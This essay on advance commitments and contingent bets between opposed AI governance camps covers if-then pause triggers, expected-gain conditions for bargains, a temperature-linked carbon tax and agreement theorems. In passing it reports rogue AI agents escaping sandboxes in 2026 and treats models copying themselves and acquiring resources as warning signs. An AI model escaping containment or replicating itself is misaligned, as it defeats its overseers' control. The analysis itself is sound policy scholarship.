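# Advance commitments between opposed camps in AI governance: bets, triggers and the record of coordination

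## The camps, their forecasts and what they might promise

People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, company rules and agreements that guide how artificial intelligence is built and used, disagree about where the technology is heading. Some expect systems that outperform people at nearly everything within a few years, and fear that nobody will be able to control them. Others expect the same systems but think engineers will keep them under control. Still others doubt that today's methods will produce such systems. A camp is a loose group of people who share a forecast about AI or a preferred policy, and it usually has no organization that can sign an agreement on its behalf. In an advance commitment, opposed camps agree on what to do if one side's forecast comes true, without first having to settle whose forecast is right.

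### A bargain and its parts

Suppose the head of an AI company puts the chance of losing control of an advanced system at one in a hundred, and a critic puts it at one in two. They cannot persuade each other, but they can agree on a warning sign. A suitable one is "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the outside world. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The company promises that if one of its models reaches that point before its security is strong enough to contain the model, it will confine the model to extremely secure settings and pause further development. The critic promises to stop campaigning for a moratorium if this has not happened by the end of 2029. The company expects that it will never have to pause,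 while the critic expects that it will.

METR proposed only the company's half. It thought such a policy should appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry, because development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise continue. METR acknowledged that this holds only if the tests are accurate, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of these capabilities without constant false alarms. A month later it reworded the page, after readers worried that the page presented conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable, worldwide pause.

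A bet is an agreement under which one side pays if an uncertain event happens and the other pays if it does not. The terms are mutually acceptable when each side expects to gain, given its own probabilities. The trigger is the observable event that activates a promise. In the example, it combines a test result with the state of the company's security. The stake is what a side gives up if the event goes against it, which can be money, reputation or a policy concession. Here the company's stake is months of development, and the critic's is his campaign.

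The company's promise is a conditional commitment of the form "if X happens, we will do Y", which writers on AI policy call an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) has the usual version, in which certain safeguards must be in place if a model has a certain capability. Such a promise is not a bet by itself, because only the company can end up owing anything.

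A pre-commitment is a promise made before the relevant facts are known, with a penalty for breaking it. A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep when the time comes, or that someone else can force it to keep. A pre-commitment may not be credible. For example, if a company agrees to a fine for breaking its word, but the fine is trivial beside the revenue from a new model, critics still should not believe the promise.

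Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, give one reason to make promises before the sign appears. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would jolt the world into a competent response, and they want preparation beforehand. But a commenter on *An AGI emergency eject criteria consensus*, an earlier proposal to settle in advance when everyone stops, liked the idea and still pointed out that everyone might carry on uninterrupted until the sign appeared.

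### Capability and harm are separate forecasts

When someone gives a probability of AI catastrophe, the number mixes a forecast of how capable AI will become with a forecast of how much harm it will do. Write C for the event that AI becomes far more capable than people within some stated period, and H for the event that AI causes a catastrophe. Then

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)

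where P(H | C) is the probability of catastrophe given that C happens. Leave the last term aside for a moment. A person who puts the risk at 10 percent may be certain of C and give harm a 10 percent chance once it arrives, or may give C only 20 percent and harm 50 percent after that. The two would report the same figure and would take opposite sides of most bets about AI progress.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI. To be consistent, he must also give at least a 50 percent chance that somebody builds it.

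Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the current technology, wrote in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) that his "p(doom)", the probability he gives to human extinction, is low but his "p(dystopia)" is high. He fears AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He thinks the problem is that people are giving too much power to unreliable present and near-future machines, not that the machines are "too smart".

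Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta and now runs AMI Labs, gives little weight to either. He told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy, in *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), observed that his disagreement with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, therefore starts with the technology, before any question of risk. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He is developing a different design, which builds an internal model of the physical world, and presents it as a better route to human-like intelligence. Anyone betting with him on capability would have to specify whether methods other than large language models count.

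Amadori, Behrens and colleagues best describe the remaining combination, very capable AI that stays under control, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026). Under what they call the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence keeps control of it and gains overwhelming power over everyone else. They draw much of this doctrine from the writing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and name him among the people who fit their categories fairly cleanly.

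| Very capable AI soon? | Catastrophic harm? | Holder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Likely | Geoffrey Irving | Irving, October 2026 |
| Likely | Unlikely, if "harm" means loss of control | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Amadori and colleagues, 2026 |
| Unlikely with current methods | Likely, short of extinction | Gary Marcus | Marcus, September 2026 |
| Unlikely with current methods | Unlikely | Yann LeCun | Alliancy, September 2026, and Forlini, October 2026 |

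Aschenbrenner's row, where the imagined company head would belong, is the weakest. A world that one state dominates through superintelligence is hardly free of harm, and Amadori and colleagues note that many adherents of the doctrine still see a significant chance of catastrophe. People at the companies don't fit the row neatly either. The same paper repeats an older estimate by Amodei of 10 to 25 percent, which includes deliberate misuse. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Amodei's more recent view, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which leaves open how likely he thinks those choices are.

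The blogger Nicholas Decker comes closer. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, while calling this the most important of all times. But he speaks only of the near term, doesn't build AI, and wrote under the sponsorship of Mechanize, a company he was helping to recruit engineers, though he says his views are independent of it. So a gap between 1 percent and 50 percent is a high estimate. Between a worried employee and a worried critic, the gap may be closer to 10 percent against 50 percent.

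Irving and Aschenbrenner would take one side of a bet on capability, and Marcus and LeCun the other. In a bet on catastrophe, Irving and Marcus would be on the same side, against Aschenbrenner and LeCun. If the bet were on extinction instead, Marcus would join Aschenbrenner and LeCun. Many developers and their most worried critics share a forecast of capability. Amadori and colleagues argue that almost everyone who thinks superintelligence is near also agrees that people could not control it unless someone first solved the problem of making it act on its operators' goals. They say the disagreement is over whether the solution will arrive in time. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two London organisations on the worried side, and may overstate the agreement, but the division they describe fits what Amodei and Irving say.

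If the company head and the critic in the imagined bargain both expect models to be able to copy themselves by 2029, they can't bet against each other on that half of the trigger. They disagree only about whether the company's security will be ready. A trigger based on capability alone would suit a deal with someone like LeCun, who expects it never to be met.

### Facts, values and policies

A bet needs an event that both sides will recognise when it happens and to which they give different odds, so they must disagree about facts and not only about values. For example, two people might both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, but only one finds that tolerable for the sake of what AI might bring. No later observation would settle their disagreement, so it gives them nothing to bet on. They could still compromise, each conceding what matters less to them, but that would not depend on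 their forecasts.

Most real arguments involve disagreements about both values and facts. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that stopping AI too little is vastly worse than stopping it too much. No future event will settle which weighting is right. But each writer also relies on a factual claim. wolajacy expects a pause to scare off investors and cause a long slump from which AI would struggle to recover, whereas Grace thinks a very long stop is unlikely. They could bet on whether development resumes within ten years of a pause, and cancel the bet if no pause occurs. The loser would have a reason to reconsider the policy without having to change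 their values.

A forecast also does not determine a policy. Marcus shares much of LeCun's scepticism about AI, but this is his reason for wanting regulation. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he called predictions of imminent human-level AI inaccurate and accused the people who make them of speeding up the race they wanted to slow. He wants a pause in building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust, until its makers can ensure it is reliable. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he added that making companies pay for damage is pointless without the right regulation. Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) that by October Marcus was warning of deaths and calling self-regulation insufficient.

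A bargain in which critics accept lighter rules if AI progress stalls would not suit Marcus. He wants rules because he finds the machines unreliable already, so a stall would give him no reason to relax them. A negotiator who inferred his policy views from his forecast would offer him the wrong terms.

Marcus and LeCun also disagree about what counts as a warning sign. LeCun blames the rogue AI agents of 2026 on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies run tests, as Constantin reported in *'I think he's completely deluded'* (2026). Marcus blames the language models themselves, and says that no search engine or route planner ever broke out of a sandbox on its own. If a bargain used "an escape" as its trigger, the two would still argue about whether the escape had revealed anything.

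People with different forecasts can sometimes back the same policy without a bet. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing but not necessarily stopping the most capable AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk, because the letter asked only for preparation. A bet is worth the trouble where people disagree about policy, for instance over when anyone should use those tools.

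### Deals with critics and deals among developers

In the imagined bargain, the promises depend on whether some event happens, and the parties give up different things. A critic who builds no AI has no development to pause, so he can offer only to end his opposition or to give his public support. The terms attract both parties because their forecasts differ.

In deals among developers, by contrast, each company's promise depends on what its rivals do, and each gives up the same thing, speed. Companies that agree on every forecast may still fail to reach a deal, because one that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to release something better. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) explains that none wants to slow first, even if all think a slowdown would be safer. The calls for pacing by Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and others in September 2026, which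 the Los Angeles Times covered in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, mostly concern deals of this sort. States can make such deals too. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), the supporter of a pause suggests that the United States and China agree now on a red line that would start a pause and green lines that would end it.

The kind of promise does not depend on who asks for it. In March 2026 the campaign StopTheRace.ai planned a protest outside the offices of major AI companies to demand that each commit to stopping research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally accepted something similar in principle, and Anthropic had shown interest without committing itself. Although the demand came from critics, it was for a deal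 among developers, because each company's promise depended on what its rivals did and the critics staked nothing on a forecast.

Each kind of promise also needs different evidence. A test gives a definite result, even if people dispute it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a company that makes its pause conditional on what others do must act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing and how they will respond, and companies seldom act on such evidence. He concludes that conditional promises are not simply easier to get than a unilateral pause.

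A single document can contain both kinds. In 2023 METR suggested that developers write an exception into their policies, allowing a company to continue past its own limit if it judged the risk from its rivals' progress unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe. Under such a clause, the critic in the example could be right about the warning sign and see the trigger met, but still get no pause because a rival that had no agreement with him had kept going.

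## How opposed forecasts can make a deal acceptable to both sides

We leave rivals aside for now and assume that the company and the critic in the imagined bargain will both keep their word. They still need terms that both can accept. Whether such terms exist depends on how likely each side thinks the trigger is and what each would gain or lose if it occurred.

### The acceptance condition

In a simplified version of the bargain, the critic ends his campaign today, and in return the developer promises to restrict its work if the trigger occurs. The critic thinks the trigger will occur with probability p, and the developer thinks it will occur with probability q. If it does occur, the critic gains B from the restriction and the developer loses C. The developer gains g from the end of the campaign, and for simplicity we assume that the critic loses the same amount.

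The developer gets g for certain and expects to lose qC on average, so by its own forecast it comes out ahead if g is larger than qC. The critic gives up g and expects to gain pB, so by his forecast he comes out ahead if g is smaller than pB. Both will sign if

qC < g < pB

Suppose the critic gives the trigger a 30 percent chance and the developer gives it 3 percent, and that B and C are both 100. The developer expects to lose 3 and the critic expects to gain 30, so both would accept any concession worth between 3 and 30. At g = 10, the developer expects to come out ahead by 7 and the critic by 20. A deal is easier still if the critic loses less from the concession than the developer gains. For example, a critic who is tired of campaigning may lose little by giving up something the developer values highly.

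In the original bargain, the critic stopped campaigning only if the deadline passed without the trigger. He would then pay with probability 1 − p by his own forecast, while the developer would expect payment with probability 1 − q. The condition becomes

qC/(1 − q) < g < pB/(1 − p)

which gives a range from about 3.1 to 42.9. The critic will offer more because he thinks he has a 30 percent chance of never paying. The drawback for the developer is that it has to put up with the campaign until the deadline.

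The gap between the two limits in the simpler deal, pB − qC, has two sources:

pB − qC = (p − q)C + p(B − C)

The term (p − q)C comes from the difference in forecasts, and p(B − C) comes from the difference between what the restriction is worth to the critic and what it costs the developer. In the example, B equals C, so the whole gap of 27 comes from the forecasts. People with identical forecasts can also make a deal, but it would be an ordinary trade rather than a bet. If both give the trigger a 10 percent chance, and the restriction is worth 200 to the critic and costs the developer 50, any g between 5 and 20 is acceptable to both.

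A deal that rests only on different forecasts creates no wealth. If the true probability of the trigger is t, the critic's real expected gain is tB − g and the developer's is g − tC. Together they gain t(B − C), which is zero when B equals C. The expected gain of 27 exists only because at least one of them is wrong. Spier and Prescott (2018), in *Contracting on Litigation*, draw the same distinction in a model of a plaintiff and a defendant who expect different results at trial. They judge contracts between the two both by the litigants' own beliefs and by a single true forecast, because people who disagree can't all be right. By the second standard, the value that the litigants think they get from going to trial is not a legitimate social benefit. Adding up what each side expects to win therefore can't justify a bargain over AI. A better defence is that the bargain replaces a deadlock with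 a rule whose outcome depends on evidence.

### When the room for a deal disappears

C is the cost of the restriction once the trigger has occurred, which may be far higher than its cost today. A model that can copy itself and acquire resources can probably also do a lot of profitable work. If AI is worth ten times more by then, C is 1,000 and the developer expects to lose 30. The critic will give at most 30, so a deal can no longer leave both better off, even though neither has changed his estimate of the odds.

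The table shows what this and other changes do to the example.

| Change to the example | Least the developer will accept | Most the critic will give | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30 | 27 |
| The restriction costs the developer ten times more | 30 | 30 | None |
| It is also worth ten times more to the critic | 30 | 300 | 270 |
| The trigger comes so late that B falls to 10 | 3 | 3 | None |
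| Both see a 60 percent chance of the same restriction anyway | 1.2 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Only the critic sees such a chance, and puts it at 90 percent | 3 | 3 | None |

A critic may well think that the restriction becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, in which case B grows along with C. In theory this restores the room for a deal, and even widens it. But the critic must then offer a concession worth at least 30 to the company, and ending a protest campaign may not be worth that much.

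The condition holds whenever p/q is larger than C/B. A critic who thinks the trigger is ten times as likely as the developer does can therefore make a deal only if the restriction costs the developer less than ten times what it is worth to the critic. If a worried critic put the chance of the trigger at 50 percent and a worried employee put it at 10 percent, the limit would be five times. A narrower restriction may help. If the company promises only to fix its security before it trains a larger model, it can keep selling the models it has, and the critic may still get most of the protection he wanted.

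Timing affects B. Suppose the critic thinks a model will probably have escaped by the time a test detects self-copying. A pause at that point might be worth only 10 to him, and he would give no more than 3 for it. An earlier trigger would be worth more to him, but it would also be more likely to occur, so the developer would ask for more in return.

Each side should count only the difference the promise makes. If both think the government would impose the same restriction anyway in six cases out of ten, the promise matters only in the other four. The most the critic would concede and the least the developer would accept then fall by the same proportion, so a deal remains possible. The deal fails if the critic expects the government to act nine times out of ten and the developer expects it never to act, because the developer wants a full concession for something the critic thinks he will probably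 get anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that a shock would produce a competent response, should value the promise more than a critic who trusts governments to react. The same test applies to the critic's concession, since the developer gains little from the end of a campaign that would have failed anyway.

### Contingent contracts in business and in court

A contingent contract is an agreement whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out, as when a chief executive's pay depends on the share price. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended such contracts to managers in the Harvard Business Review article *Betting on the Future* (1999). They argue that negotiators who disagree about the future can base a deal on that disagreement instead of letting it stop them. They also think such contracts offset negotiators' biases, reduce the better-informed side's advantage, expose deceit,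 share risk and motivate people to perform.

The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* describes a builder who says he can finish an extension in two months and a customer who doubts it. The customer offers a 5 percent bonus if the work is on time and asks for a 5 percent penalty if it is late. A builder who thinks he has a 90 percent chance of finishing on time expects to gain 4 percent of his fee. A customer who puts that chance at 30 percent expects to save 2 percent of the fee. The builder also has a reason to work faster, just as a company whose trigger depends partly on its security would have a reason to improve that security.

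But the customer may know less about building. Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor whom the Program on Negotiation cites, warns that a sceptical homeowner could be misinformed and overpay through the bonus. This partly conflicts with Bazerman and Gillespie's claim about the better-informed side. A contingent contract protects the customer against a builder's false promise, because the builder pays for it, but not against a true fact that only the builder knows. An AI developer sees its own test results before any critic does, so if it is eager to promise a pause for a small concession, the critic should wonder what those results show.

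Negotiators may also fail to notice that a bet is available. Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005), in *It's a Bet!*, ran two experiments on when people think of one, varying the relationship between the negotiators and how accountable each was to someone else for the result. In the first, participants negotiated a deal in which both could gain, and the researchers recorded whether they built a contingent agreement and their joint gains. The second tested the same idea with a written scenario. As predicted, people were less likely to build a contingent agreement, or to look for ways to use their differences, when their concern for the relationship and their concern about accountability were out of balance.

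A campaigner who must answer to angry supporters and has no relationship with the company they are negotiating with seems to have that imbalance. The experiments are only suggestive here, because a laboratory exercise cannot reproduce years of public hostility.

Lawsuits are better evidence that opponents will sign such terms, because the parties are actual adversaries with real money at stake. Under a "high-low" agreement, the defendant guarantees the plaintiff a minimum payment and the plaintiff accepts a maximum, whatever the jury decides. In one medical malpractice case, such an agreement cut a $30 million award to $5.3 million. Spier and Prescott report from their earlier work that about 80 percent of more than 2,700 sampled cases in New York State's summary jury trial program had a high-low agreement. They also cite data from a large insurer in which contested claims with above-median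 risk were four to five times as likely to have one as those with below-median risk.

That last finding suggests that many litigants sign to avoid risk, and not because they want to bet. The acceptance condition above leaves risk out, since it counts only average gains and losses. In Spier and Prescott's model both parties dislike risk. If their forecasts of the award follow normal distributions with the same variance σ² but different means, μp for the plaintiff and μd for the defendant, the best contract between them is a fixed sum plus a fixed share of whatever the court awards. Under their assumptions the share works out as

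(μp − μd) / ((ap + ad)σ²)

where ap and ad measure how strongly each dislikes risk. For example, suppose the plaintiff expects $100,000 and the defendant $60,000, with a standard deviation of $50,000, and set both measures at 0.01 per thousand dollars. They would leave 80 percent of the award to depend on the trial. If the standard deviation doubled, they would leave only 20 percent. So when the outcome is very uncertain, cautious people who disagree just as much will make a smaller bet. A developer that a long pause could bankrupt would likewise want more than 3 for a 3 percent chance of one.

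In the same model, however, litigants who can write contingent contracts are less likely to settle, which increases the number of trials and the money spent on them. Opposed camps in AI might also put off a real compromise if each was confident of winning its bet. Litigants also have an advantage over these camps, because a court will announce a result, usually within a few years, and can then enforce it.

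### What a refusal reveals

If the developer says the trigger has a 3 percent chance and a pause would cost it 100, it should be glad to accept a concession worth 10. If it refuses, it may privately put the chance above 10 percent. The Program on Negotiation recommends contingent contracts partly for this reason, since someone whose promises are truthful should be happy to take the bet, perhaps after a little negotiation.

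The terms people propose can be just as informative. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that wanted an artist to put a lot of time into a set of designs and offered her a royalty on sales. It would have done better to convince her that it expected to sell many sets, but the offer suggested that it feared selling only a few. The company eventually agreed to a generous fixed fee and so took on the risk itself. Similarly, a developer that offers to pause for a week after the trigger is met, but refuses to discuss a year, may reveal that it thinks the trigger is likely to be met.

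But a developer can refuse g = 10 without having lied. It may think it would lose more than 333 from a pause, and 3 percent of 333 is about 10. It may hope to get 25, knowing that the critic would go as high as 30. Or it may doubt that the critic can call off the campaign.

The developer may also distrust the test. The q in the condition is the chance that the trigger fires, including by false alarm. Suppose the developer thinks the real danger has a 3 percent chance of appearing, and that if it never appears, there is an 8 percent chance of a false alarm. The trigger then has almost an 11 percent chance of firing, and an honest developer should turn down 10. METR's worry about constant false alarms from tests therefore matters for whether anyone will sign, as well as for whether the policy works.

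Some people refuse good bets because they haven't thought them through. Niederle and Vespa review experiments in which people chose badly unless the problem was laid out so that they focused on each relevant contingency. When making the offer, a negotiator could therefore ask the developer separately what it would gain if the trigger never occurred and what it would lose if it did.

With so many innocent explanations, one refusal is weak evidence. Suppose an observer thinks the developer's private q is equally likely to be 3 percent or 20 percent. If a developer at 20 percent would always refuse and one at 3 percent would refuse four times in ten for other reasons, a refusal raises the observer's probability of the higher figure from 50 to about 71 percent. The observer would learn more from a series of offers in which the critic raised the concession, shortened the pause or let the developer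 choose who runs the test. If the developer still refused after the critic had met each complaint, its stated forecast would be hard to believe. Observers can judge the critic in the same way. A critic who claims a 30 percent chance and won't give up 10 either doubts his own number, doubts the promise, or cares less about the pause than he has said.

### A carbon tax tied to temperature

Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph in Canada, proposed a deal of this kind for climate policy in 2007. One camp expected greenhouse gases to cause rapid warming and wanted a high tax on emissions, while the other expected little warming and wanted no tax or a small one. He suggested letting the temperature decide. In the version that the economics site Econlib quoted, the tax in US dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide would be

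20 × the three-year average temperature anomaly in the tropical troposphere, in °C

The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and an anomaly here is a departure from the average temperature for 1979 to 1998. Each country would update its tax rate once a year. At the time the formula gave $4.70, which implies an anomaly of about 0.235°C. McKitrick cited a forecast by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, that this region would warm by 0.2 to 1.2°C per decade. The tax would rise by $4 to $24 per decade if the panel was right, and would stay low if the sceptics were.

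Stephen McIntyre, who runs the sceptical blog Climate Audit, where *The T3 Tax* (2007) appeared, described the idea as calling everyone's bluff. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Breaking the Climate Change Stalemate* puts it more gently, saying that people who doubt the warming would expect a low tax and so not worry about its cost, while people who fear it would expect the tax to rise and so not worry about weak policy. McKitrick, himself a sceptic, told a critic that his proposal struck him as close to doing nothing, because he expected the tax to start low and then taper off.

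*Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule* (McKitrick and Lee, 2017) tests the idea in a mathematical model of voting. The voters hold different beliefs about future warming, and each prefers a tax path that fits those beliefs. The model compares a fixed tax with one that a rule updates over two periods as new information arrives. Each voter expects the updated tax to move with the path he prefers. Support for the fixed tax falls as the voters' beliefs grow further apart, but the updating tax wins a majority however far apart they are. The result is also somewhat robust to strategic, dishonest voting.

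A toy example, much simpler than their model, shows why the spread of forecasts matters. Five voters want taxes of $0, $10, $40, $70 and $80 because they expect different amounts of warming, and each will vote only for a tax within $15 of the one he prefers. A fixed tax of $40 gets one vote, while a rule that ties the tax to actual warming can get all five, because each voter expects it to produce the tax he wants. If their preferred taxes ranged only from $30 to $50, the fixed $40 tax would also get all five votes.

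This result depends on a voter's forecast affecting the tax he wants, and for some people it doesn't. Robert Bradley, who took part in the debate on the energy-policy blog MasterResource, wrote that even a penny per ton would be too high. He rejected any carbon price as a new source of government revenue, so no temperature reading would change his position. Voting in Washington State also suggests that people who choose by ideology can reject a tax that their own forecasts should make them like. Voters there rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018, and a precinct's votes on unrelated measures predicted most of the variation in support.

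Robert Murphy, another free-market economist, doubted that any version could satisfy even people who did respond to forecasts. In his post on MasterResource, he argued that the tax would have to start low, or the sceptics would pay heavily for a harm that might never appear. To satisfy people who expected a catastrophe, it would then have to climb steeply at the first sign of warming. He imagined a tax that doubled after a rise of 0.1°C and quintupled after another 0.1°C. But a brief natural spike in temperature could then trigger a crushing tax even if the sceptics were right. And if natural cooling hid the warming for five years, the tax would stay too low while emissions continued.

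McKitrick replied that every climate policy requires somebody to choose a starting price under uncertainty, and that his price would at least correct itself. Averaging over 12 to 36 months would smooth out the weather, and he thought some variation was justified because extra warming does more damage on top of a natural spike. He argued that if people knew the panel was right, firms would anticipate the higher tax and plan for it, and that otherwise nobody could choose the right policy in advance.

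Murphy (2010), in *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises*, answered that McKitrick had missed the point. Murphy was asking whether there was any tax that both an alarmed writer such as Joe Romm and a committed sceptic would sign, which did not require a perfect policy for comparison. He thought there probably was not. He then proposed a tax that started at $100 a ton and fell for each 1 percent by which temperatures lagged behind the panel's models. Sceptics who believed their own forecasts should expect it to fall quickly. If they still refused it, he wrote, one could just as easily accuse them of bluffing.

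The 2007 numbers support Murphy. McKitrick's tax would start at $4.70 and take about 40 years to reach $100 if warming was at the top of the panel's range, or nearly 240 years if it was at the bottom. Someone who thinks $100 is the right tax today would therefore expect the tax to be too low for decades, even by his own forecast. He might still sign if the alternative was no tax, since $4.70 and a chance of more is better than nothing, but he would be foolish to sign if he expected a stronger law soon.

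McKitrick also asked the alarmed camp to accept more than a low starting rate. *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* (2013) proposed a tax starting at about $10, which he calculated could pass $200 by 2100 at the upper end of the forecasts. He insisted that the tax replace all other carbon regulation and that governments use the revenue only to cut other taxes. He admitted that a low tax would not force emissions down, so people who feared warming would have to give up every existing rule on emissions at once for a tax that would do little until the warming arrived. In the acceptance condition, g is large and B comes late.

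The delay troubled other readers too. After the New York Times columnist John Tierney praised the plan, a letter to the paper objected that 1.3°F of warming over 150 years had already settled the question. The letter, reprinted in the blog post *John Tierney as Climate Referee?* (2009), added that even if all emissions stopped at once, the surface would still warm as much again. If that is right, by the time the damage shows up in temperature readings, people have already committed themselves to more of it.

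McKitrick answers in the 2013 essay that the tropical troposphere should warm earlier and more strongly than the surface, and that investors look ahead. A company building a pulp mill cares about the tax ten years from now, so it would act before the temperature rose. He also endorsed a proposal by the legal scholar Shi-Ling Hsu for a market in which companies could buy contracts covering the tax up to 30 years ahead. An earlier proposal on Econlib went further and would set the tax by the market's forecast of the temperature. That would remove much of the delay if traders took the warming seriously. If they were sceptics, the price would stay low and the alarmed camp would be no better off.

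The parties to an AI bargain must also choose between a design like McKitrick's tax and one like Murphy's. Under the promise in the example, the company develops freely until a test shows danger, so the critic bears the risk of waiting. The terms could instead restrict development now and relax the limits each time a test failed to find the danger. A confident developer should expect those limits to end soon, but it would lose money in the meantime. Both arrangements would respond to the same tests, but the opposed camps would still have to agree on whether development starts out free or restricted.

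The two sides would also have to agree on what to measure. McKitrick chose the tropical troposphere because climate models predicted that greenhouse gases would warm it quickly, while changes in the sun, ozone or land use would affect it much less. He averaged two satellite records, one from Remote Sensing Systems and one from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. A commenter's plot on Climate Audit showed considerably more warming in the first record than in the second for most of the period, though the gap had been closing since early 2005. The commenter also calculated that the tax would have fallen from $6.00 in April 2005 to $4.69 in May 2007. That drop of more than a fifth in two years is large compared with the projected rise, which was as little as $4 in a decade.

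Another commenter on Climate Audit feared that a tax would politicise the measurements themselves, since a government that wanted revenue could favour instruments that read too warm. From the opposite camp, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected that no temperature series was good enough for the purpose, according to McKitrick's account on MasterResource. McKitrick replied that this was the kind of admission he wanted to draw out. If the data could not support his tax, he argued, scientists should improve them before anyone imposed any climate policy. That reply is less neutral than it sounds, because waiting for better data would give the sceptics the policy they already wanted. Someone can also have good reason to think that warming is dangerous without trusting one satellite series to set a tax to the nearest dollar.

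No government is known to have adopted a carbon tax that follows the temperature. David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, wrote in his foreword to McKitrick's 2013 essay that no government showed any sign of relying even mainly on a uniform carbon tax, which the proposal required. Later work on adjusting such taxes has kept people in charge of the rate. Aldy's *Carbon Tax Review and Updating* (2019) proposes "structured discretion", in which regular reviews of the science, the economics and other countries' actions inform each change in the tax. Reviewers can consider evidence that a single temperature measure misses, but they can also disagree about what it means, and the two camps would then be arguing over the forecast again.

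## Whether the disagreement will last and whether evidence will settle it

A bargain based on different forecasts works only if the forecasts stay different. If discussion brought the company and the critic to the same forecast before signing, they would have nothing to bet on. They could also wait and choose a policy later if events were sure to make their forecasts converge. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, rational people should end up with the same forecast.

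### Why rational people should agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing any evidence. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

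Suppose the company and the critic both initially give the trigger a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The company runs a private test, and the result is four times as likely if the trigger never occurs as if it does, so the company lowers its estimate to about 3 percent. The critic hears something from a former employee that is four times as likely if the trigger does occur, so he raises his to about 31 percent. They now look as far apart as the pair in the earlier example. But once they announce their numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they cancel out, and both sides return to 10 percent without revealing what they learned. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

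Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, reached a similar conclusion about trade. Their traders are risk-averse and start with an allocation that is Pareto optimal by their prior beliefs, meaning that no exchange could make one of them better off without making another worse off, by their own estimates. Even after receiving private information, they can never agree on a trade. *Learning and belief based trade* gives a short argument for the case where everyone has the same prior. People trade voluntarily only if they expect to be at least as well off, so a trade would improve on an allocation already assumed to be optimal. The critic who wonders why a developer is so eager to bet is reasoning in the same way.

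The common prior is the premise that most clearly fails between AI camps. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls this assumption problematic for real disagreements, and adds that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. A company has a commercial reason to sound calm and a campaigner has a reason to sound alarmed, so each may discount what the other says publicly.

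Without a common prior, Milgrom and Stokey's result no longer rules out a first bet. A critic who puts the danger at 30 percent and a company that puts it at 3 percent would each expect to gain from a bet, so their starting allocation is not Pareto optimal. Once they have made the best bet available, private news should give them no reason to make another if they interpret news in the same way. Morris calls this condition "concordant beliefs" in *Trade and Information*. People with concordant beliefs may disagree about how likely the danger is, but they agree on how likely each test result would be if the danger were real and if it were not. AI camps may not meet this condition either. LeCun and Marcus, for example, drew different lessons from the same escaped agents.

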